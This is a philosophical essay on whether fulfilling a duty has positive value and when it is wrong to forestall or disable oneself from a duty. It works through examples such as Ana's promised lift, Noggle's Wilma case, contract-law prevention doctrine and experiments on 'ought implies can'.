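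Smith thinks we would forbid too much if we tried to save the symmetric view with a rule that nobody may promise to do what would otherwise be wrong. Dean Allen wants to hire Marilyn Jones to run the Chemistry Department, but she will only come if he promises her three new posts, which English and History need more. If she comes, she will run the department well for years and bring in large grants. With Smith's numbers, making and keeping this promise is worth 16, while the best Allen can do without promising is worth 11. The 16 comes from the good that Jones and the posts would do and includes no credit for keeping his word, so on the asymmetric view Allen should make his promise and Baker should not make hers.

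The asymmetric view doesn't stop Baker from profiting if she makes the promise anyway. Once she has made it, keeping it is worth 2 and breaking it −2, so she should give Classics the money. Smith accepts that a clever agent could exploit this. She suggests that a wrongly made promise may create no obligation unless somebody has relied on it. The difficulty also depends on the size of the penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty is small enough, Baker ought to break it.

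Smith rejects two reasons people give for thinking that keeping a promise has value: it makes others trust you, and it often takes effort. He replies that trust is a consequence of keeping some promises, not part of keeping a promise as such. A castaway on a desert island who keeps a promise to his dying companion earns nobody else's trust. And keeping a promise is no achievement for someone who promised to do what she wanted to do anyway.

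Her other examples compare people who do the same thing with and without a promise. Pete pledges $25 to his old university and pays it. Tom declines to pledge but later gives $25. If the university did not rely on Pete's pledge, it is hard to see how he has done anything better than Tom. In another example, a lifeguard promises a frantic mother to do everything possible to save her child. If the lifeguard keeps her word, she has done no better than one who makes the same effort without promising. But if both give up too early, the one who promised has done something worse, because she has broken her word as well as failed in her job.

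These examples rest on intuition, but most people would probably agree that Ana could not make her week morally better by promising more lifts.

Other philosophers have used the same observation in arguments about whether to have children. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, holds that our reasons to make people's lives go well are conditional on those people existing, much as the reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made it. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, which criticizes this account, notes that aiming at "if I promise, I keep my promise" is equivalent to aiming not to make a promise that I then break. Someone who never promises meets that aim as fully as someone who promises and delivers. Aaron (2022), in *Analogs and Acting for People's Sake*, rejects the comparison between promising and procreation, but the case against crediting kept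 promises doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Stacey and the dean

Promises are unusual because people choose to make them. Smith and David Black later extended the asymmetric view to duties in general, including those that arise from other people's requests. Their example is Stacey, who provides technical support at a university. At nine o'clock she expects that the History Department will soon ask her to install five computers, and that the dean will ask her to set up a projector. Her job obliges her to do both tasks if asked, but at ten she will not have time for both. If she explains this to the dean now, he will not ask.

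It seems obvious that Stacey should speak to the dean and then install all five computers. She would be forestalling a duty by preventing the dean's request that would trigger it, but she would do so openly and in order to do another job properly.

Suppose that setting up the projector is worth +8 if the dean has asked for it, and failing to do so is worth −8. Installing all five computers for History is worth +5, and installing only two is worth two-fifths of that, or +2. To make these values asymmetric, we can lower success to zero and keep the difference between success and failure the same for each duty. Failing the dean is then worth −16, and installing only two computers is worth −3, because it was 3 points short of the full job.

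| What Stacey does | Symmetric view | Asymmetric view |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the dean and installs all five computers | 5 | 0 |
| Says nothing, then sets up the projector and installs two computers | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Says nothing, then installs all five computers and ignores the projector | 5 − 8 = −3 | 0 − 16 = −16 |

On the symmetric view, Stacey should let the dean ask, do the job he requests, and leave three of History's computers in their boxes, because the 8 points she gains for the projector outweigh the 3 she loses on the computers. On the asymmetric view, she should warn the dean, because that is the only way to avoid failing anyone. Giving violation a value of zero and fulfilment a value of +16 would not solve the problem for the symmetric view, since Stacey would then gain even more by acquiring the extra duty.

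The example works only if the 8 points come from the duty itself. If a lecture would fail without the projector and nobody else could set it up, Stacey might have a good reason not to put the dean off. But her reason would be to save the lecture, and it would apply whether or not the dean had asked. The asymmetric view allows for such reasons, as it does for the good that Jones would do in Chemistry.

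### The formal argument

A defender of the symmetric view could reply that fulfilling a duty is worth something, but much less than 8. Smith and Black prove that fulfilling a duty can't have any positive value if five assumptions hold. For example, Stacey might owe History her time and be able to give more or less of it. She either has no duty to the dean or has one and fulfills it, and all her other duties stay the same.

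- If giving History more time is better when Stacey has no duty to the dean, it is also better when she has one and fulfils it, and vice versa.
- If having and fulfilling a duty to the dean is better than not having one for some amount of time given to History, it is better for every amount.
- Amounts of time form a continuous scale, like the points on a line.
- Whenever one option has more deontic value than another, we can give it a higher number.
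- It is never better to give History less time in order to acquire and fulfil a duty to the dean. Smith and Black call this "no perverse recommendations".

Suppose that fulfilling a duty to the dean is better than not having one. Then each amount of time has two numbers, a lower one without the duty and a higher one with it. There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can pick a fraction between each amount's two numbers.

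The ban on perverse recommendations keeps these pairs from overlapping. Giving History 60 minutes with no duty to the dean must be better than giving it 59 minutes and fulfilling such a duty, so the lower number for 60 minutes is above the higher number for 59. The same holds for any two amounts, however close. Each amount of time therefore has its own fraction between its two numbers. That is impossible, because a continuous line has more points than there are fractions. So if all five assumptions are true, fulfilling a duty cannot be better than never having it.

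The proof is valid, but a critic could reject the ban on perverse recommendations, which forbids Stacey from taking even one second from History for a new duty, however important that duty is. Someone who thinks that fulfilling duties is valuable will expect it to be worth a second. The proof shows that this belief implies people should sometimes give less to those they already owe in order to acquire another duty and fulfil it. The argument's persuasiveness therefore depends more on our reaction to cases like Stacey's than on the mathematics.

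A critic could also keep the ban but stop assigning numbers to options. The critic could rank options first by how badly they violate duties, and count fulfilled duties only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. Stacey would then never short-change History, and fulfilling duties would still count for something. Ordinary numbers cannot represent this ranking if violations come in continuous degrees, but they can if violations come only in whole steps, like computers installed, and in that case the proof fails. Even a tie-breaker has odd results, though, because Pete's pledge would make his gift better than Tom's.

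The assumptions that treat the two duties as separable are less open to objection in this example, though moral considerations sometimes interact. The proof also does not show that fulfilling a duty is exactly as good as having none. It allows that fulfilling one is worse, which Smith and Black reject as implausible.

Lee-Stronach points out in *Duty and Ignorance* that the zero point is arbitrary on the kind of scale philosophers normally use for such values. The asymmetric view is really the comparative claim that doing something because one must is no better than doing the same thing without having to.

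### Does a promise justify or only require?

Lin, in *Promising to Do Wrong*, agrees that the symmetric view implies the wrong advice for Baker but doubts Smith's reason for treating keeping and breaking differently, which is that Pete's course of action is no better than Tom's. Lin gives the example of Sandra, who promises her secretary that she will go to the grocery store on Saturday but innocently mixes up the days and goes on Sunday, with hardly any effect on the secretary. Lin argues that if Pete's promise did not make his action better, Sandra's did not make hers worse, so breaking a promise should count for nothing too.

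This objection is weaker than it looks. Sandra made an honest mistake, which gives her an excuse, so people may be reporting only that they would not blame her. She could still have done something slightly wrong. If she had remembered the promise and gone on Sunday because she couldn't be bothered to keep it, more people would probably think she had wronged the secretary. Lin also assumes that there can be more reason to do one act than another only if it makes the world better, which many people who believe in duties would deny.

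Lin also discusses a proposal by Earl Conee, who gives no value to keeping or breaking a promise and looks instead at motives. On this proposal, Baker should not make her promise because she would make it out of favouritism. That explains what is distasteful about Baker, but it makes the rightness of an act depend on why someone does it. On some views, including Ross's, as Hurka notes, motive and wrongness are separate. Someone who holds such a view will prefer to treat Baker's favouritism as a ground for blaming her.

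Lin's own solution uses Joshua Gert's distinction between the requiring strength and the justifying strength of a reason. Requiring strength makes it wrong not to act on the reason, while justifying strength can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit build a formal theory on a similar idea, that reasons may justify an action without requiring it. For instance, Ana's wish for a quiet evening may justify refusing a stranger a lift, but she does nothing wrong if she gives the lift anyway.

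Lin proposes that a promise increases the requiring strength of doing what one promised. A promise could therefore put pressure on Baker to give Classics the money without better justifying her neglect of other departments. This is an attractive explanation of why she can't make her scheme acceptable by promising Classics the money.

But promises do sometimes seem to justify acts that would otherwise be faults. If Ana misses her sister's dinner to drive Ben home, as she promised, the promise is her defence. The asymmetric view can explain this without giving her any credit for driving. Suppose stranding Ben counts −10 and missing the dinner counts −4. Driving is the right choice because it leaves her with −4 instead of −10.

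A negative total therefore doesn't show that someone acted wrongly. Smith and Black judge that by how far an act falls short of the best available option, and Ana's act doesn't fall short.

### The duty to find out

Smith herself saw that giving fulfilment no value raises a difficulty for theories on which people's duties depend on what they believe. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, sets out an example Smith published in 2014. Claire, a personnel manager, has to lay off one of two employees. She ought to choose the one she believes is less productive or, if she has no belief about that, the one she believes was hired more recently, who is Max. She could find out which is less productive, and it seems clear that she should.

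If Claire investigates, she will acquire and fulfil a duty to lay off the less productive employee. If she does not, she will have and fulfil a duty to lay off Max. On the symmetric view, fulfilling the first duty could be worth +2 and fulfilling the second +1, so she ought to investigate. But if fulfilling either duty is worth zero, as the asymmetric view holds, she gains nothing by investigating. Smith took this as an objection to belief-based theories of duty, not to the asymmetric view.

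She defended the zero with another example. One friend asks Devon to look after a cat, another asks Devon to look after a goldfish, and each can easily find somebody else. Breaking a promise to feed the cat would be worse than breaking a promise to feed the goldfish, but that difference gives Devon no reason to choose the cat. If it did, people ought to seek out the most serious obligations they could fulfill.

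Swenson accepts this about Devon but thinks Claire is different. An employer who cannot afford to pay a living wage, and pays as near to it as possible, may be doing all she ought to do. Something about the result is still regrettable, because it falls short of an ideal of justice. Likewise, if Claire lays off Max without checking, she falls short of the ideal of laying off the less productive person. The ideal for promises is only to keep the ones you have made, and Devon meets it whichever pet he takes. Swenson notes that we could assign zero to acts that meet the ideal and negative values to acts that don't. Claire can then have a duty to investigate even if nobody earns positive credit for fulfilling a duty.

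Lee-Stronach objects that Swenson never defines what it means to come closer to an ideal. If Claire could only measure productivity by invading her employees' privacy, investigating would not obviously bring her closer to justice. Lee-Stronach prefers to compare expected values. Suppose laying off the right person is worth 0 and laying off the wrong one about −1. If Claire thinks the two employees are roughly equally likely to be less productive, laying one off now has an expected value of about −0.5. If her investigation would be 99% accurate, laying one off afterwards has an expected value of about −0.01. She should therefore investigate, even though no outcome has a positive value.

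The calculation changes the problem somewhat. Lee-Stronach counts it as a failing if Claire lays off the more productive employee, even if she didn't know that employee was more productive. In Smith's example, laying off Max in ignorance fulfils the duty Claire has at that time. So the solution suits people who think the facts matter to how well someone has acted, but those who think duties depend strictly on a person's beliefs may not accept it.

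Suppose stranding Ben after he has asked for a lift counts as −10, and Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that his unread message asks for one. Leaving the message unread and staying at home then has an expected value of −8. She has a strong reason to read it, although she would earn no credit for doing what it asks.

### What a kept duty does for blame

Deontic value measures reasons for acting, not blame, but we would expect the two to be connected because people with the same motives and knowledge usually deserve more blame for a more serious wrong. If fulfilling a duty is worth zero, it averts blame for breaking that duty but doesn't reduce blame for anything else. Suppose Ana keeps a promise to a colleague and breaks an equally serious promise to Ben. Using the earlier values of 10 for keeping a promise and −10 for breaking one, the symmetric total is 0, as though she had done nothing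 wrong. The asymmetric total counts the kept promise as 0, so it is −10, which seems fairer to Ben.

The question is more complicated when someone fulfils one duty by violating another. Suppose Ana leaves the injured cyclist by the road because she has promised to collect Ben. Leaving the cyclist counts −100, and breaking the promise would count −10.

| What Ana does | Her total | Best total available | Shortfall |
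|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cyclist to collect Ben as promised | −100 | −10 | 90 |
| Leaves the cyclist to watch television, having promised nothing | −100 | 0 | 100 |

Her total is the same in both cases, so keeping the promise has not offset anything. But if blame depends on how far she fell short of the best she could have done, she deserves slightly less blame for going to collect Ben, because even the right choice would have involved breaking the promise.

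Hurka discusses two ways of measuring how serious a wrong is. On the "absolute strength" view, only the strength of the violated duty matters. On the "gap" view, we subtract the strength of any duty the person fulfilled in the process. Hurka favours the gap view for duties to do good. If you ought to save ten people from drowning but save only six because you want to catch the start of a television programme, you have done less wrong than if you had saved nobody.

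Hurka finds the gap view less convincing for duties such as not stealing or killing. If someone steals money to pay a debt and does pay it, the theft does not seem much less serious. A doctor who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five has still done something terrible. But it also seems wrong to ignore the five when judging the killing, since killing one person to save two would be worse.

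Hurka therefore suggests counting both the absolute strength and the gap. If killing one person were permissible only to save at least twenty, killing one to save five would be as serious as failing to save twenty people on the absolute strength view and fifteen on the gap view. Giving the two views equal weight makes the figure seventeen and a half. Hurka admits that this is untidy, and he has no decisive argument against using the gap view throughout.

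On Hurka's account, Ana's promise to Ben could make her failure to help the cyclist less serious, because that was a failure to do good. If she stole a car to keep the promise, it would reduce the seriousness of the theft much less. So even if keeping a promise earns no credit, it can sometimes make an accompanying wrong less serious, and how much depends on which duty the wrong violates.

Hurka also thinks some people deserve praise for doing their duty, though not for keeping promises or refraining from murder. The Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien could take pride in keeping his country out of the Iraq War, assuming that was right, because of the great harm he prevented. F. W. de Klerk had a duty to help end apartheid, but the Nobel Peace Prize he shared with Nelson Mandela still seems fitting. Hurka allows that people may have to make some effort to deserve such praise, and that someone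 who saved a hundred lives by pressing a button might have no reason to be proud.

These examples do not refute the asymmetric view, because we could be praising people for the good they did rather than for fulfilling a duty. If de Klerk had had no obligation to end apartheid, we would hardly admire him less for helping to end it.

On the asymmetric view, having no duty is worth as much as having one and fulfilling it, so Stacey does nothing worse by putting the dean off than by letting him ask and setting up the projector. Nor is Ana at fault merely because Ben never asks and her duty to drive never takes effect. (If she knows that she would break a promise, she may even have a duty not to make it.) If she is to blame for staying out of reach, the fault must lie elsewhere, perhaps in her motive, in the harm to Ben, or in taking away the choice she had promised him.

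## When is it wrong to avoid a duty?

People often avoid duties without doing anything wrong. Ana could have told Ben from the start that she would not drive him home, or warned him not to count on her, and he would have had no complaint. Noggle (2018), in *Impossible obligations and the non-identity problem*, discusses a reviewer's example. You expect a friend to ask you for a lift to the airport on Tuesday. You don't want to go, but you know you will say yes unless you already have plans, so you book a root canal for that day. When your friend asks, you say no and mention the dentist. This is a little cowardly, but it would be harsh to call it wrong, since you were free to say no anyway.

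Another of Noggle's examples is a lecturer whose turn it is to teach the dreaded 8 a.m. class next semester. He can only get to campus that early by car, so he gives his car away, then announces that he can't be obliged to teach the class because he has no way to get there. Most people would think he has done something wrong. Some would think it worse than a plain refusal, because he wants everyone to agree that he is blameless.

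### Harm to the person the duty protects

The simplest explanation is that avoiding a duty is wrong when it hurts someone. Ben relied on Ana's promise instead of booking a taxi, so he is stuck in the rain whether she has refused to drive or lent out her car. A warning helps because it gives him time to make other plans, even though it doesn't release her from the promise. Harm can also explain why avoidance is sometimes worse than refusal. Ben can start walking at six if Ana says no then, but he may wait for an hour first if she has switched off her phone.

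On this explanation, avoiding a duty is not wrong in itself. If a friend of Ben's happens to be at the station with a car, Ana has at most risked spoiling Ben's evening.

Noggle thinks some avoidance is wrong even when nobody suffers. He imagines a philosophy professor who barely passed high school calculus but volunteers to teach advanced calculus, because it meets at a pleasant hour and gets him out of teaching business ethics at eight. The professor teaches it badly and tells his dean that nobody should blame him for failing to do what he can't do. Noggle then adds excellent tutors, who are paid whether or not anyone comes and are glad of the experience, so the students do at least as well as they would have with a competent teacher. He still thinks the professor acted wrongly. That seems right, but unless the professor knew how good the tutors were, he put his students' education at risk,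 and someone who thinks harm is what matters could say that taking this risk was what he did wrong.

### Duties that come from other duties

A duty can create further duties. Smith and Black give the example of a hunter who would fail to lock up a new gun if he bought one. They say his duty to store guns safely gives him a derivative duty not to buy the gun, meaning a duty that exists only because of another duty. Similarly, Ana's promise to drive Ben this evening seems to give her a duty not to part with her car this afternoon.

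A derivative duty to keep the car helps explain when Ana did wrong. Many philosophers accept a principle they trace to Kant, that "ought implies can", which means nobody has a duty to do the impossible. At six, with the car gone, Ana cannot drive Ben. If the principle is right, she has no duty to drive him then, and she breaks none by staying at home. She must have done wrong earlier, when she broke the duty to keep the car by handing over the keys.

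Such duties have limits. Noggle points out that the lecturer must not give his car away, but he doesn't have to move closer to campus or buy a second car in case the first breaks down.

Breaking a derivative duty should also be no worse than breaking the duty it comes from, and it may be less serious. If stranding Ben still counts as −10, and Ana thinks in the afternoon that he has a 50% chance of asking, then lending the car has an expected value of −5. Refusing him at six would count as −10. So derivative duties can explain why self-disabling is wrong, but not why it would ever be worse than refusing.

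Forestalling is harder to explain this way. A duty to drive Ben if he asks requires Ana to have a car if he asks, but it doesn't obviously require her to let him ask. If she had promised to mend a neighbour's roof if it leaked, she could clear the gutters so that it never leaked, and the neighbour would thank her. But that would remove the need for a repair, whereas switching off her phone only prevents Ben's request and leaves him needing a lift. To say that she has broken a derivative duty, we have to suppose that her promise to Ben covered more than the drive. If Owens is right that the promise gave Ben the choice of whether she must drive, a duty to stay reachable follows fairly naturally.

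People may also have a derivative duty not to take on a duty they will break. James Woodward argued in 1986 that it can be wrong to create an obligation that one is bound to break. In his example, as Noggle reports it, Xavier promises Penelope that he will do two things, knowing that doing one will prevent him from doing the other. David Boonin replied with a simpler explanation, that Penelope already had a right not to be given false promises and Xavier violated it by making them. On that view, the example doesn't show that creating an obligation one is bound to break is wrong in itself.

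A further difficulty arises when a duty would be broken only because the person would choose not to fulfil it. Suppose Ana knows that if Ben asks, she will refuse, although she could drive. Should she switch off her phone so that he can't ask? According to actualism, what people ought to do now depends on what they would in fact do later. Ana will break her promise if Ben asks (−10) but not if he can't ask (0), so she ought to switch off the phone. According to possibilism, what she ought to do now depends on the best she could do later, so she ought to leave the phone on and then drive. Smith and Black write as if actualism were true, but note that the two views agree about their examples, in which people always go on to do the best thing available.

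The views differ on Ana's case, and actualism seems too lenient because it makes her own unwillingness to keep the promise a reason to avoid it. An actualist could soften this by pointing out that she has a better option, which is to ring Ben in the morning and ask him to release her from the promise.

### Duties to have duties

Sometimes people ought to take on a duty or keep one they could get rid of. If Ben is coming home from hospital on crutches, perhaps Ana ought to promise him a lift. A parent could end the duty to raise a child by giving the child up for adoption, but may have good reason not to.

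If fulfilling a duty has zero value, as Smith and Black hold, that value can't explain why it is right to promise Ben a lift or to go on being a parent. Smith and Black conclude that moral theories need a consequentialist component, a part that tells people to consider how much good their actions would do. Ana should promise because the promise lets Ben leave hospital today without worrying about how to get home.

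They allow exceptions. If Ana had promised her mother that she would promise Ben a lift, she would have a duty to make Ben that promise, and so to take on another duty, regardless of how much good that did. But this explains one duty by an earlier one, and we could ask in turn why she should have made the promise to her mother.

On the consequentialist component, the strength of Ana's reason not to avoid the duty depends on the details of the case. If the last bus has gone and Ben is on crutches, she has a strong reason to leave her phone on. If a bus would get him home just as quickly, she has hardly any. The details also matter for what she does with her car, because a neighbour might need it more urgently than Ben does. Unlike the explanation based on harm to Ben, this component counts the neighbour's interests too. Ana's other duties still apply, so Smith and Black's view does not allow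 her to do whatever produces the most good.

Judging by consequences also leaves out Ana's motive. If she lends the car to a neighbour who badly needs it, the loan does just as much good whether she wants to help him or only wants to get out of the drive. That seems a reasonable view of the loan, but we would think better of her if she wanted to help.

### Wilma and Pebbles

Noggle's explanation is about the attitude behind the act, and he develops it through an example from Boonin. Wilma has a condition that will make any child she conceives incurably blind unless she first takes a cheap medicine for two months. She ignores her doctor's advice to take it and soon conceives a daughter, Pebbles, who is blind. But Pebbles's life is well worth living, and Wilma pays for everything Pebbles needs because of her blindness.

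Most people think Wilma did something wrong, but it is difficult to say what. If she had waited two months, a different egg and sperm would have met, and she would have had a different child instead of Pebbles. So Wilma has not made Pebbles worse off than she would otherwise have been, and nobody else seems to have a complaint. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Noggle raises three problems for the claim that Wilma broke a duty to Pebbles. First, Pebbles did not exist before she was conceived, and he finds it implausible that we owe anything to people who may never exist. Second, once Pebbles did exist, nobody could prevent her blindness, so if ought implies can, Wilma had no duty to prevent it. Third, even if Wilma had such a duty, Pebbles would probably waive it, because she would not be alive if Wilma had fulfilled it. Noggle compares her to an unconscious accident victim,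 who we assume will not object afterwards to the surgery that saved him. Derek Parfit first raised this third problem.

Boonin accepts that Wilma did nothing wrong. Noggle replies that parents could then deliberately have children whose lives were only just worth living, if those children could not have existed otherwise. One could instead argue that Wilma should have had a sighted child because the world would have been better for it. But the same reasoning seems to imply that someone who can rescue only one of two children must not choose the blind one, which Noggle finds repugnant.

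He proposes instead what he calls the Principle of Deliberate Impossibility. It is wrong to do something deliberately if:

- you expect it to make some later act impossible for you,
- that later act would have been obligatory if you had not made it impossible, and
- its being impossible is the direct cause of its not being obligatory.

The last condition excludes the root canal case. You have no duty to drive your friend to the airport because you never agreed to, not because you will be at the dentist, so the principle doesn't apply.

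Noggle assumes that parents have a duty to protect any actual child of theirs from blindness. Wilma expected that conceiving when she did would make it impossible to protect the resulting child. If she could have protected the child, she would have had a duty to do so. So it was wrong for her to skip the medicine and conceive. The argument doesn't rely on a duty to a merely possible person.

One might object that Wilma had no child when she acted, while the calculus professor already had a duty to teach his students properly. Noggle thinks this depends on how we count duties. If we count them narrowly, the professor owes nothing to a student called Cal until Cal signs up, which happens after the professor volunteers. If we count them widely, the professor has a standing duty not to have students and teach them badly, and Wilma has a standing duty not to have a child and fail to protect it.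 Either way, the two cases are alike. This is a good reply, but on the wide reading, forestalling a duty by keeping its trigger from occurring is a way of complying, since someone can meet Wilma's standing duty by never having children.

### Contempt for duty

Noggle still has to explain why Wilma's choice is wrong if Pebbles would waive any complaint. He asks what Wilma would have done if she had given birth to a different child, whose blindness she could prevent by undergoing a procedure just as inconvenient as the medicine. Her attitude is depraved if she would have refused, and devious if she would have agreed, because in that case she accepts the duty but chooses to make herself unable to carry it out. People who take a duty seriously regret being unable to fulfil it, and don't make themselves unable on purpose. Wilma can be devious in this choice without realising it or being a devious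 person in general.

To show that such a fault can remain after a waiver, Noggle describes two people who each promise to drive Ann to the airport. Rhoda's car breaks down on the way. Carl would rather go drinking, so he drives back and forth through building debris outside his favourite tavern until nails puncture his tyres. Ann misses her flight, the plane crashes, and she is delighted to have been let down. Noggle thinks Carl's conduct is still worse than Rhoda's. Since Rhoda did nothing wrong, he infers that Carl acted at least somewhat wrongly.

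Ann can forgive Carl for the missed flight, but according to Noggle she can't excuse his contempt for his duty, which doesn't wrong her or anyone else in particular. Noggle calls the duty not to disable oneself "second-order", meaning that it is about how we treat our other duties.

The contrast between Carl and Rhoda may not prove as much as Noggle wants. Carl had no idea the plane would crash. When he drove over the nails, Ann wanted her lift and had not released him, so perhaps he wronged her and was lucky. Her later gratitude may make her unwilling to complain without making what he did permissible.

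Noggle has another pair of cases that avoids this problem. A billionaire with a contagious disease catapults gold cubes onto a neighbouring island as gifts, doing so at night to avoid hitting anyone, but accidentally breaks a man's arm. Another billionaire throws gold cubes at strangers because she enjoys seeing people get hit, and correctly predicts that they will waive their complaints when they see what hit them. She also breaks someone's arm. Both victims keep the gold and don't mind. Noggle thinks the second billionaire still acted wrongly and the first did not.

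But someone who follows Ross in separating motives from wrongness could say that a waiver can make an act permissible while leaving the person who did it open to blame for their motive. Noggle's examples show fairly convincingly that something is wrong in the cases of Carl and the second billionaire, but not whether the fault lies in the act or the agent.

His principle also needs some flexibility. Boonin raised the case of Betty, who is like Wilma except that no medicine would help, so any child she has will be blind. The principle seems to imply that she would be wrong to have children. Noggle replies that Betty would have to give up ever having a child, while Wilma only had to put up with inconvenience. When a duty requires that much sacrifice, he thinks, failing to comply may be less wrong or not wrong on balance. He adds that people would be less willing to excuse Betty if her child's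 life would be barely worth living, which suggests that they are weighing the sacrifice against the seriousness of the duty.

This is sensible, but it means that deliberately disabling oneself counts against an act without always making it wrong. Ana needs the same allowance if she lends her car to a neighbour who has to get his wife to hospital. She knows she won't be able to drive Ben, so she meets every condition of the principle, but she has done the right thing.

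If she lends her car just to escape the drive, she is in much the same position as Carl. If she switches off her phone, the principle doesn't apply. She could still drive, and the only reason she has no duty to is that she hasn't been asked. Yet she is treating her promise as something to get out of, just as she would be if she lent the car. If that attitude makes self-disabling wrong, it is hard to see why it wouldn't make forestalling wrong too, so Noggle's explanation seems to cover more cases than his principle does.

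### A test for blameworthy avoidance

The explanations conflict most clearly when nothing bad happens. Suppose Ana wants to avoid the drive, and a friend of Ben's turns up at the station by chance and takes him home at once.

| Explanation | Ana switched off her phone | Ana lent out her car | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to Ben | Wrong only as a risk | Wrong only as a risk | The act |
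| Derivative duty | Wrong if she owed it to Ben to stay reachable | Wrong | The act |
| Good consequences | Wrong if she could expect more good from staying reachable | Wrong if she could expect more good from keeping the car | The act |
| Noggle's principle | Not covered | Wrong unless she had a good enough reason | The act |
| Noggle's point about attitude | Devious | Devious | The agent, and for Noggle the act as well |

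These verdicts are easier to reconcile if we ask separately whether the act was wrong and how much Ana is to blame. To judge the act, we can ask whether she deprived Ben, without a good enough reason, of something she already owed him, such as the chance to ask or a driver with a car. To judge blame, we can ask whether she did it to get out of the duty, or knew it would get her out of it and didn't care. One sign is whether she would still have lent the car if that hadn't got her out of driving Ben. Another is what she did next, since someone who regrets letting Ben down will ring him or book him a taxi.

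This test gives plausible results for most of the examples. You owed your friend nothing when you booked the root canal. Stacey, the technician who told the dean she would be too busy to set up his projector, hid nothing from him and left him free to ask anyway. The lecturer already owed his department a class, and he gave away his car to get out of teaching it. If Ana lends her car without remembering Ben, she still does something wrong, but we would blame her for carelessness, not scheming.

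The exception is Wilma, whose choice the test doesn't count as wrong because she owed Pebbles nothing before Pebbles existed. Anyone who is sure it was wrong will need either Noggle's idea that contempt for duty can itself make an act wrong or another solution to the non-identity problem.

The test also doesn't imply that avoidance is generally worse than refusal. An avoider may also deceive the other person or leave them waiting, which makes things worse, as it would in other situations. But a person who refuses to Ben's face, and doesn't care how he gets home, can show just as much contempt for her promise as one who lends out her car. Experiments would be needed to show whether people actually blame the two equally.

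### Preventing a condition in contract law

Courts have had to decide whether people owe a duty after obstructing the condition that would trigger it. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, has a rule similar to UNIDROIT's for the company that bribed an engineer. If the party who owes the duty prevents or hinders the condition in bad faith, the condition no longer has to occur for the duty to apply.

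In *Moore Brothers Company v. Brown & Root, Incorporated* (2000), the Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied this "prevention doctrine" to the building of a toll road in Virginia. Brown & Root, the general contractor, had agreed to pay its subcontractors only if the road's owners paid it first. Brown & Root knew that the road might need a thicker base under the pavement, which would cost extra. The lenders wanted to be certain of the total cost, so Brown & Root and the owners moved the examples of such changes from the main contract to a side letter, which they kept from the lenders, and assured the lenders that they expected no substantial changes.

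The subcontractors built the thicker base. An arbitrator ordered the owners to pay for it, but they didn't have the money, because nobody had arranged the funding. Brown & Root then argued that its own duty to pay had never arisen. The majority held that Brown & Root had to pay anyway. The subcontractors only had to prove that its conduct had "contributed materially" to the owners' failure to pay, not that the owners would have paid if Brown & Root had been honest.

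The judges disagreed about whether it had. Judge Wilkins, dissenting on this point, noted that no lender had testified that it would have provided more money if it had known. He also stressed that under Virginia law the obstructing conduct must be wrongful and go beyond the party's legal rights. The majority required wrongful conduct too, and it sent the subcontractors' claims for an early completion bonus back to the trial court because deceiving the lenders about the pavement didn't show that Brown & Root had wrongfully hindered payment of the bonus.

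This requirement limits how much we can learn about morality from the doctrine. The doctrine doesn't penalise someone merely for doing what they were entitled to do, even if that stops a condition from occurring. To apply it to Ana, we would first have to know whether she was entitled to switch off her phone, which is the question we started with.

English law rejects the doctrine altogether. In the UK Supreme Court's *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (2025), the buyers of three ships had agreed to pay 10% deposits into special accounts and to supply the documents needed to open them. They breached the contracts by not supplying the documents, so nobody could open the accounts. The sellers ended the contracts and claimed the deposits as a debt. The buyers replied that the sellers could claim only for their losses and had none, because the ships were by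 then worth more than the agreed price.

The court unanimously held that the sellers could claim only damages. It objected to treating an unfulfilled condition as fulfilled, which it regarded as a legal fiction, and thought damages for the breach were an adequate remedy. According to CMS's *Contract is King*, the court called the contracting parties' implied duty to help each other perform the contract "not controversial".

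If Ana wrongfully switched off her phone, the American approach would treat her as if Ben had asked and she had not come. Under the English approach, she would have to answer for switching it off, and she might have very little to answer for if Ben's friend took him home at once.

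## How are people judged who make themselves unable to do their duty?

Suppose Ana lends out her car at noon so that she won't have to drive Ben, and at six he asks for his lift. If "ought" implies "can", she has no duty to drive him then, which suggests that anyone can escape an unwelcome duty by making it impossible to fulfil. Defenders of the principle can reply that at noon she had a duty to keep the car. Critics say that at six she still ought to drive Ben, even though she can't.

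How far the principle protects Ana depends on why we accept it. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, describes several reasons philosophers have given. One is conceptual: duties limit which of the available options a person may take, so it is hard to make sense of a duty to take an option that isn't available. Another is fairness. Suppose Walter has promised to pick up a friend from the airport, but he is in a coma with both legs broken. If his wife insists that he still has to go, she is indirectly blaming him for something beyond his control.

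The fairness argument doesn't apply to Ana, because she had control over the car. Someone who accepts the principle only because of that argument can therefore make an exception for people who make themselves unable to do their duty, while someone who thinks the principle follows from the meaning of "ought" has to apply it to them too.

Researchers can try to test the conceptual claim. In *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) compare it to the claim that all bachelors are male. People who know what "bachelor" means, and know that Pat is not male, will deny that Pat is a bachelor. If "ought" implies "can" in the same way, people who know that someone can't do something should deny that she ought to do it.

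### Adams misses lunch

In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc and colleagues (2016) report three experiments. In the first, Adams has promised to meet his friend Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one story he leaves at 11:30 and his car breaks down fifteen minutes later. In the other he decides he doesn't want to have lunch with Brown after all, and he is still at home at 11:45. In both stories he can't get there by noon.

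Participants read both stories and rated, from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that at 11:45 it was still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, but 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home. One participant commented that Adams "won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to". The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) reports 79 participants, presumably in this experiment, since the second had 195.

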